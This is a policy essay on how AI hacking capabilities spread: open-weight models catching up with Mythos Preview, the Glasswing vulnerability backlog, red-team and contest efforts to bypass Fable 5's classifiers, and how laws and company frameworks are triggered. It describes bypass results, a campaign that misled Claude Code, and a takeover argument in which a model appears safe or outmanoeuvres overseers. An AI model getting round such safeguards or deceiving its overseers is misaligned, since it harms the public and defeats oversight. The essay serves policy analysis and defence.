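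Two other evaluators also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6. One of them, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was less reliable than its closed counterparts. In a suite of long attacks, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges.

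The non-profit SaferAI tested models on both hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. This makes misuse easier for people who don't know how to modify a model. Refusals would not have stopped people who do, since CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

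### What the lag is counted from

These lags run from one model's release to another's, so they leave out the time the first developer held its model before releasing or announcing it. If h is that time and l is the lag, an equally capable open-weight model arrives h + l after the capability first existed.

Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so this estimate uses its announcement date, 7 April 2026, in place of a release date. Staff had got the model 42 days earlier, on 24 February. Adding UK AISI's four to seven months to the announcement date gives a window from 7 August to 7 November 2026, which is five and a half to eight and a half months after staff got the model. If an earlier snapshot already had the capability, the delay since it first existed is longer.

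Starting from the wrong date shifts the window considerably. Adding the same lag directly to 24 February gives late June to late September, while adding it to the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June gives October to January.

Open-weight developers also have an interval between having a capability internally and releasing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used the time for evaluation with vetted security partners, then released the weights under a permissive licence. The release was therefore around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 185 days after its staff got the model. If GLM-5.3 matches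 Mythos Preview, the estimate was right.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the kind of rival the company expected when it restricted Mythos Preview. In the ExploitBench hacking test, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

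Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic is not a neutral tester, because it competes with Z.ai and presents its own safeguards as an advantage. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

It is less certain that GLM-5.3 meets the threshold used here for Mythos Preview, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major systems without a person directing the work. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so it doesn't test whether a model can find unknown ones. In one of Anthropic's sessions, the model found new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack, but human researchers took part.

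A broader measure also suggests a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber tests. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be correct, since a model can match Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws and still be worse at hacking overall.

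A general lag is therefore a rough guide to any one capability. UK AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to justify the warning. The Decoder reports that in a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, and could not solve the hardest levels of ExploitBench. Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights at the end of July, only about a month before GLM-5.3's.

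Open-weight models probably supplied the ability to find vulnerabilities about two months before GLM-5.3 supplied much of the ability to exploit them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security companies had found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities.

### How other developers get there

A rival can train its own model from scratch at any time because it needs nothing from the first developer. Keeping a model secret or delaying its release does not slow this work, as the 16-day gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests.

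A rival can also use the first developer's methods as soon as someone publishes or leaks them, which may be before the first capable model exists. Even an announcement with no technical detail helps rivals, because they learn that the capability is achievable and can put more money into pursuing it.

A rival can distill a model only once it can get that model's answers, normally at limited access or public release, or earlier if someone inside the company leaks them. Graphistry, one of the companies that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. It is possible given the dates, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 54 days after GPT-5.5 came out, so GPT-5.5's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of training.

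Safeguards may slow distillation of the capability they block. A student model learns from the answers it receives, so if a classifier sends every exploit request to a weaker model, the student learns only the weaker model's exploit skill. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. If that is right, distillation closes the gap in general ability faster than the gap in blocked skills. A rival would then need a bypass or a partner's account to copy a blocked skill, and might find it quicker to train for the skill directly.

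Better training methods and cheaper chips reduce the money needed to reach a given level of capability, which opens all of these routes to more developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5, released five and a half months earlier, scores 150.0. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI did, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation may also account for some of the saving.

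Suppose, hypothetically, that the first developer spends $300 million to train a model to a certain capability threshold, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A rival can do it for $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three. Falling costs like these can spread a capability from a few companies to dozens and then hundreds. The first developer benefits from the same savings and can spend them on a stronger model, so it may stay ahead indefinitely. But rivals can still reach the original threshold, because it stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls.

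The cost of running a model matters as well as the cost of training it. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A government could not stop misuse on such hardware by monitoring data centres.

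### The adaptation buffer

A developer that holds back a capable model gives everyone else time to prepare before rivals catch up. In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, based a strategy on this delay. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone else's hands. She considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to make the most of "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, the Cognitive Revolution's page for a podcast interview with her, defines an adaptation buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

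Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that these controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They want governments and companies to also reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

The buffer is shorter than the access interval whenever a developer initially keeps a capability secret. For Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, the access interval was about 185 days if nothing ended it before GLM-5.3. The buffer was 143 days because most defenders outside Anthropic didn't know about the capability at first and so couldn't act on it. A developer can lengthen the buffer without changing its release plans by telling defenders sooner.

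Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use a buffer. By early June, as Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports, the partners who had received Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fixing them has gone much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck follows the public ledger in which Anthropic records what happens to the flaws it reports:

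| | 8 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic claims | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The September figures date from less than two weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so they fairly reflect the ledger's contents when the buffer ended. In the following two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

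The ledger is probably missing some fixes, because partners may have fixed flaws in their own products without listing them, and a maintainer may ship a fix before anyone updates the entry. Some findings are also not real vulnerabilities. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received. But even if the real number of fixes were ten times the number listed, it would be about 2,200, or less than 6% of the November findings.

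Finding a flaw now takes a model and some money, but a person who understands the program still has to confirm the report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. VulnCheck complains that Anthropic's scanner for open-source software leaves much of the checking to the maintainers. A longer buffer would therefore do little good unless maintainers also had more people to handle the reports.

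A fix doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their machines. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major Linux distributions, still listed their versions as vulnerable. By then a security researcher had seen what looked like people searching the internet for affected servers.

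Published fixes can even help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A delay of a few weeks between publishing a fix and shipping it was less dangerous before an open-weight model could do this. Software makers now have to shorten that delay. They could have started this preparation in April without access to Mythos Preview.

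Defenders probably could not have found every flaw in five months. In mid-October OpenAI spent about $1.2 million running an unreleased model on the Linux kernel and got 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account full control of the machine. During the ten-day run, other contributors fixed more than 100 similar flaws. Glasswing gave defenders a head start on a very large backlog, but most of it remained when the open-weight model was released.

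### Was the buffer worth having?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the danger was ever large enough to need a buffer. His post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. When he wrote the post, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents but no disaster.

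He published the second essay on 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people were calling "Black October". He largely stands by his claim, but says he is nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

Lambert is probably right that predictions of immediate chaos were exaggerated. His evidence is weaker on what would have happened after a leak in April, because defenders would have had no notice, whereas they had nearly five months' notice before GLM-5.3 arrived. The spike in disclosures that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted after Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret, because a disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw before an attacker did. VulnCheck attributes the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws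 to Anthropic, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models also help defenders, including small projects that could never get a partner's account.

The lag could also change, because it depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to publish their best weights. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that they can hesitate. If all of them stopped, the public-misuse date would depend on bypasses, theft and unsafeguarded releases. But one company that kept publishing would be enough to end the buffer, so a developer planning its safeguards can't rely on the others' restraint.

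The buffer is harder to use against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within weeks, but vaccines, better disease surveillance and stricter screening of DNA orders can take years. There is also less evidence about the lag in biology, since UK AISI's figures cover only hacking and SaferAI evaluated only one model. If open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology too, most of the preparation has to happen before any model has the capability.

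## What depends on the date of public release?

A developer can't control when rivals catch up, but it decides when its own customers can start using a model, and therefore when they can start misusing it. Once anyone can sign up, the developer needs safeguards that work, evidence of how well they work, and people watching for attempts to get around them.

The public can misuse a model's hazardous capability from the day of release only if the safeguards are useless. If they work, someone has to find a bypass first, and a skilled, patient attacker can do that much faster than a novice. Claude Fable 5 is the best example, because Anthropic published results from several groups of testers before a reported bypass led to the model's withdrawal three days after release.

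### What Anthropic prepared

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). To train the classifiers against cyberattacks, the company collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the kinds of bypass that worried it most, and added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks because those make widespread abuse possible.

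Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone a safety margin. With a wide margin, someone who finds a way to get slightly past a classifier's boundary gets help only with requests that are probably harmless, whereas with no margin they would get dangerous help. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that ordinary users would find the extra blocking frustrating.

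In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it expects the classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) The product stays on sale for much longer than that, usually months. The company plans to make a bypass so slow and difficult to find that it can detect and stop one before anybody uses it at scale. It keeps 30 days of records as part of that plan.

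### How much effort a bypass took

A task-specific bypass gets a model to complete one harmful task, while a universal bypass unblocks most or all harmful tasks of a kind. A universal bypass is more dangerous because an attacker has to find it only once. Anthropic gave most of its testers a set of realistic tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a system. Its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so any failures were probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

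Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, and others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | a few hours, then about two days | Fable 5 | single answers, then sometimes several steps of a malicious task |
| Trajectory Labs | five days to adapt a method developed on earlier safeguards | Opus 4.8 | exploited one Firefox flaw, but found no universal bypass |
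| Public contest run with the testing company Gray Swan | about 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 | two task-specific bypasses, both on simpler tasks |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | none |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | up to 400 turns per attempt | Fable 5 | completed 5% of short tasks |

Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known bypass techniques. The model complied with none of them. So a novice who copied a technique from the internet would probably have got no harmful answers, while UK AISI's specialists got single answers within hours.

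UK AISI warned against treating its times as a measure of how strong the safeguards are, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic therefore knew on release day that a government team had a partial bypass and was working to extend it.

The contest results are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of hours, because participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers can do both. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. Since the attacker and the tasks were the same, this comparison is the best evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than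 earlier ones.

More hours of testing can uncover a universal bypass, as an earlier public test shows. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a previous version of its classifiers, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Private testers had already spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal bypass. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the public test. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal bypass.

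If testers find universal bypasses at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about 76% of the time (e^(−1,000/3,700) ≈ 0.76). So the contest would probably have found no universal bypass even if the new safeguards were no stronger than those of 2025. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different subjects under different rules.

Release also brings far more testing than any contest does. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour a day looking for a bypass, they would spend 2,000 hours a day in total, twice as many as the entire public contest.

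### Why novices usually wait longer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bypass takes 40 hours of expert work to find. An expert who works on it for eight hours a day finds it in five days. Someone equally skilled who spends two hours a week needs 20 weeks, and a person without the skill may never find it. If the expert publishes the method, everyone can use it the same day, including people without the skill.

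Publishing a bypass also alerts the developer, which can then train its classifiers to block it, so attackers who want to keep using a bypass have to keep it private. As a result, the public-misuse date for skilled attackers can fall within days of release without anyone outside noticing, while novices may get access only for short periods, after a bypass is published and before the developer blocks it. The developer's main defence against a private bypass is monitoring, because it can't block a method it doesn't know about.

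The best-known case of misuse of a released model fits this pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. The group got into a small number of them. It got past the safeguards by misleading the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and banned accounts as it identified them over a roughly ten-day investigation.

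The safeguards of the time did not prevent that campaign, but monitoring cut it short. Developers' reports of such campaigns cover only the misuse that developers catch, so they can't show how often more careful attackers succeed. Developers also have an interest in showing that their monitoring works.

### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. CyberScoop mentions another cybersecurity researcher who claimed to have done the same.

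On 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

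The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also cut off the vetted partners who used Mythos 5. They had nothing to do with the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and it gave them nothing new because they already had Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations.

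During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes this, and adds that users had already complained about Fable 5's restrictions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. It had been available for three days before the suspension.

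### How serious was the bypass?

With the bypass, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work.

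Trump administration officials disagreed. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

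Part of the disagreement is about what makes a bypass serious. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

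Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. It might score high on the other two, since Anthropic officials described it to the administration as relatively simple. The government's reported concern is how easily others could find the bypass, which is a fair worry. But an easy bypass does little harm if people can get the same help from an unrestricted model, so ease alone is a poor reason to withdraw a product.

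Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the report, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. But the comparison it published covers only the tasks in the report, so it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same method on a harder target, where the weaker models would fail. Testing the method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete would largely settle the question. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a serious failure.

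The dispute affects when the access interval ended. If Anthropic is right, the bypass did not give the public the ability to build advanced exploits, and the interval continued past June. If the method would have worked on harder targets, the interval may have ended by 12 June, 108 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, rather than after about 185 days, when GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

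### Safeguards change after release

A test on release day measures only the safeguards in place that day. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked most of biology and chemistry because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. On 7 August, it loosened the biology classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%, with the largest benefit for everyday health and educational questions.

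Its September successor, Fable 5.1, also has looser cyber classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they produce 60% fewer false alarms than before, partly because they now let users search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and the company found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

Each time a developer loosens a model's classifiers, the effect is like a small public release. Even if the weights stay the same, users can now get help that the classifiers used to block, and earlier tests provide little evidence about what the loosened classifiers will let through. A developer that tests thoroughly only before launch could make a hazardous capability public through an update months later.

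The means of fixing bypasses also need to be in place on the day of release. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a team to watch for bypass reports around the clock and a programme through which security researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5. This was three weeks after the release and more than two weeks after the suspension. Earlier contests had given some researchers a way to report problems, but a public channel would have been most useful when outsiders were first trying the model.

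### The argument against delaying release

If safeguards hold for only days against experts, developers have a reason to keep a capable model back for longer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in the summer of 2026. It argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

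The argument concerns an AI takeover, in which either a misaligned model (one with goals that nobody intended) or a small group of people controlling a model gains power over everyone else. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company uses its best model internally to do AI research, and that model helps build a stronger one.
2. The internal model's goals shape the goals of its successor.
3. After enough rounds, the company has a model that could take over if it were released.
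4. By then it is probably too late to stop the release, so people have to intervene while the earlier models are still working inside the company.

The fourth step needs the most support. The author gives several reasons why a safety check before release could fail. The model might be able to appear safe when it isn't, or to outmanoeuvre the people trying to prevent its release. Competitors and governments would press for the release of something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it.

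Each delay in public release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those everyone else can see. Governments and the public then have less time to understand what is coming, and people with access to the best models gain an advantage. Outside researchers also lack better tools for safety work and the newest models to study. The author thinks that giving access to a few selected partners would not provide most of the benefits of public release.

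The author tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the author considers the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level quite low. The author acknowledges that release has a large downside, since competitors can use a public model to speed up their research or train their own models on its answers. Fable 5's classifiers against distillation and the development of rival frontier models are meant to reduce this downside.

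### The case for waiting

Delaying public release reduces misuse in the short term, as the AI Futures essay acknowledges. The first public model that could help someone cause a catastrophe would be less dangerous if it came out later, after defenders had used it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) also favour giving defenders this head start. Project Glasswing did so, although repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

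A delay also gives the developer time to improve its safeguards, and the automated attacker's results suggest that Anthropic's work on them between April and June helped. If the company had put the new model on sale with only Opus 4.8's usual safeguards, the attacker might have completed more than half of the test tasks instead of 5%. The tasks were mostly simple, so the results don't show how many serious attacks the delay prevented.

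Delaney and Acharya also worry about hidden models. They propose requiring companies to tell the US government more about their internal models and having government evaluators test models earlier in development. The government would then know more without attackers getting access to the models, though outside researchers and the public would benefit less.

### What the choice depends on

The effect of delaying a release depends largely on whether development continues during the delay. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one point a month on some scale. If it releases a model one month after building it, the public is one point behind on the day before release. If it waits four months and keeps working, the public is four points behind. If it stops development for the three extra months, the gap stays at one point. OpenAI paused some of its training while it prepared GPT-6 Astra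 for release, which comes closer to the essay's condition than holding back a finished model while building the next one.

Another factor is how soon AI can do AI research without people. If a model can't yet do most of the work, the first step in the takeover argument would happen slowly, and a gap of a few months is less dangerous. In June 2026, METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic likewise found that the model did not come close to replacing its researchers. Both judgements favoured waiting then, but they become weaker with each better model.

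Much of the conflict disappears if a developer can release most of a model's capabilities and withhold only the hazardous ones. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a classifier, so ordinary customers could see how good the model was at programming or research, but not at hacking, the ability defenders and governments most need to understand. A safeguarded release provides many of the benefits the AI Futures author wants, but the rest have to come from selected partners, published tests and demonstrations.

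The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh a misuse disaster in the next few months against a takeover some years later, and no test can settle that. People who think a released model could soon help kill thousands of people will temporarily accept a longer gap before public release, but those who agree with the author that misuse risk from current models is low, and who take a takeover seriously, will want earlier release.

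### Biology and hacking

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity need to find the same flaws, so blocking a request often blocks a defender. Long delays therefore do considerable harm to defenders without privileged access. A short delay gives software companies time to repair at least the worst flaws. Fable 5.1's approach of releasing the ability to find flaws before the ability to exploit them suits this field fairly well. Attackers can also use it to find flaws, so defenders who can repair quickly gain the most.

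The AI Futures author thinks that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that developers can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. Few people need step-by-step help with a dangerous virus for legitimate work, and a developer can give vetted scientists access separately, as Anthropic planned to do. These are reasons to release the model early with strict biology safeguards and to keep those safeguards much longer than the cyber ones. A few extra months before release would do little to improve biological defences, which take years to build.

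But biology safeguards probably also have to be stronger to be worth relying on. A complete cyberattack takes many steps, so a bypass that extracts only single answers, like UK AISI's first one, may not be enough for a novice to carry one out. In biology, a few correct answers to the right questions might supply the missing part of a plan, and the user would still have them after the account was banned. The published tests of Fable 5 that report how long testers spent all concern its cyber safeguards, so they don't show how long its biology safeguards would hold against the same experts.

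## Which dates do company policies and laws act on?

Company policies and laws attach duties to only some of these dates. Most duties start when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, some start when its staff begin to use the model, and a few start while the model is still in training. None can start exactly on the capability-existence date, because a developer usually works out that date afterwards. Rules meant to guard against the capability start when the developer concludes or suspects that a model has it, or forecasts that it will.

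### The rules and their triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, calls for Risk Reports on its models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates security against theft from safeguards on a model's use.

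California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with it. The legal entries below are based on Maheshwari and colleagues and on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which examines these laws as they stood in January 2026.

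| Rule | Trigger | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | a model in development reaches the level | confirmation | security controls |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | large-scale use by staff | internal use | safeguards against misbehaviour by the model |
| OpenAI, High in biology or cybersecurity | use by outsiders | limited access or public release | safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, Critical | a model reaches the level, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | confirmation, or earlier | safeguards during development |
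| OpenAI, marginal risk | a rival's model reaches High or Critical without comparable safeguards | replication | none, but OpenAI may relax its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | a model is public when the report appears | public release | cover the model |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Anthropic determines that an internal model could add significant risk | after a judgement by the company | cover the model |
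| Google DeepMind | high-stakes internal use that could undermine human control | internal use | mitigations, given as illustrations |
| SB 53 and RAISE | a third party gets the model | limited access or public release | publish a transparency report beforehand |
| SB 53 and RAISE | a decision to use the model "extensively" inside the company | internal use | review the risks and safeguards |
| SB 53 and RAISE | three months pass | none | send regulators a confidential summary of internal-use risks |
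| SB 53 and RAISE | a critical safety incident | none | report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
| EU Act and Code | the developer places the model on the market | limited access or public release | detailed Model Report |
| EU Act and Code, on a disputed reading | the developer's own use | internal use | some or all of the same duties |

No rule in the table starts on the public-misuse date. An incident report may follow that date, but only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is the only rule that responds to a rival's progress, and it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's capability, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. The release of an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 could make this clause relevant.

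The state laws also set no minimum standard of safety. A company has to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and then follow it, but it can comply fully with a weak plan.

### What OpenAI's Critical level required

OpenAI's policy generally requires safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical, but the table shows that some High duties start earlier. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its models can do. OpenAI may choose a snapshot during training to test. It also commits to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

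For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. But in its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the same framework. Two weeks earlier, it had said only that it would "evolve" the document, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was in preparation.

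Critics have called the condition for resuming development circular, because the company that has to stop also decides what would allow it to restart. The company had not published its standard for restarting before it needed one. OpenAI paused a lot of work in August but continued some smaller-scale training and evaluation, so whether it halted "further development" depends on how broadly one reads that phrase.

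OpenAI described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. It requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After deciding in early August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The confirmation date therefore triggered stronger protection, although outsiders could not have read in advance what that protection would be.

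OpenAI has since proposed an earlier trigger. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), even if nobody has established that the model has crossed a threshold. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear engineering. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

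These changes go further than the law requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond current legal requirements.

### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws are weak because they borrow an assumption from ordinary product regulation, that a company develops a product, finishes it and then sells it. A company can use an AI model internally for important work for months without ever selling it.

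SB 53 and RAISE both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so it is unclear which internal uses they cover. The term could mean many users, many hours, access to important systems or heavy reliance on the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. It would require developers to supply code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deploying noncompliant models would not apply to models kept in-house.

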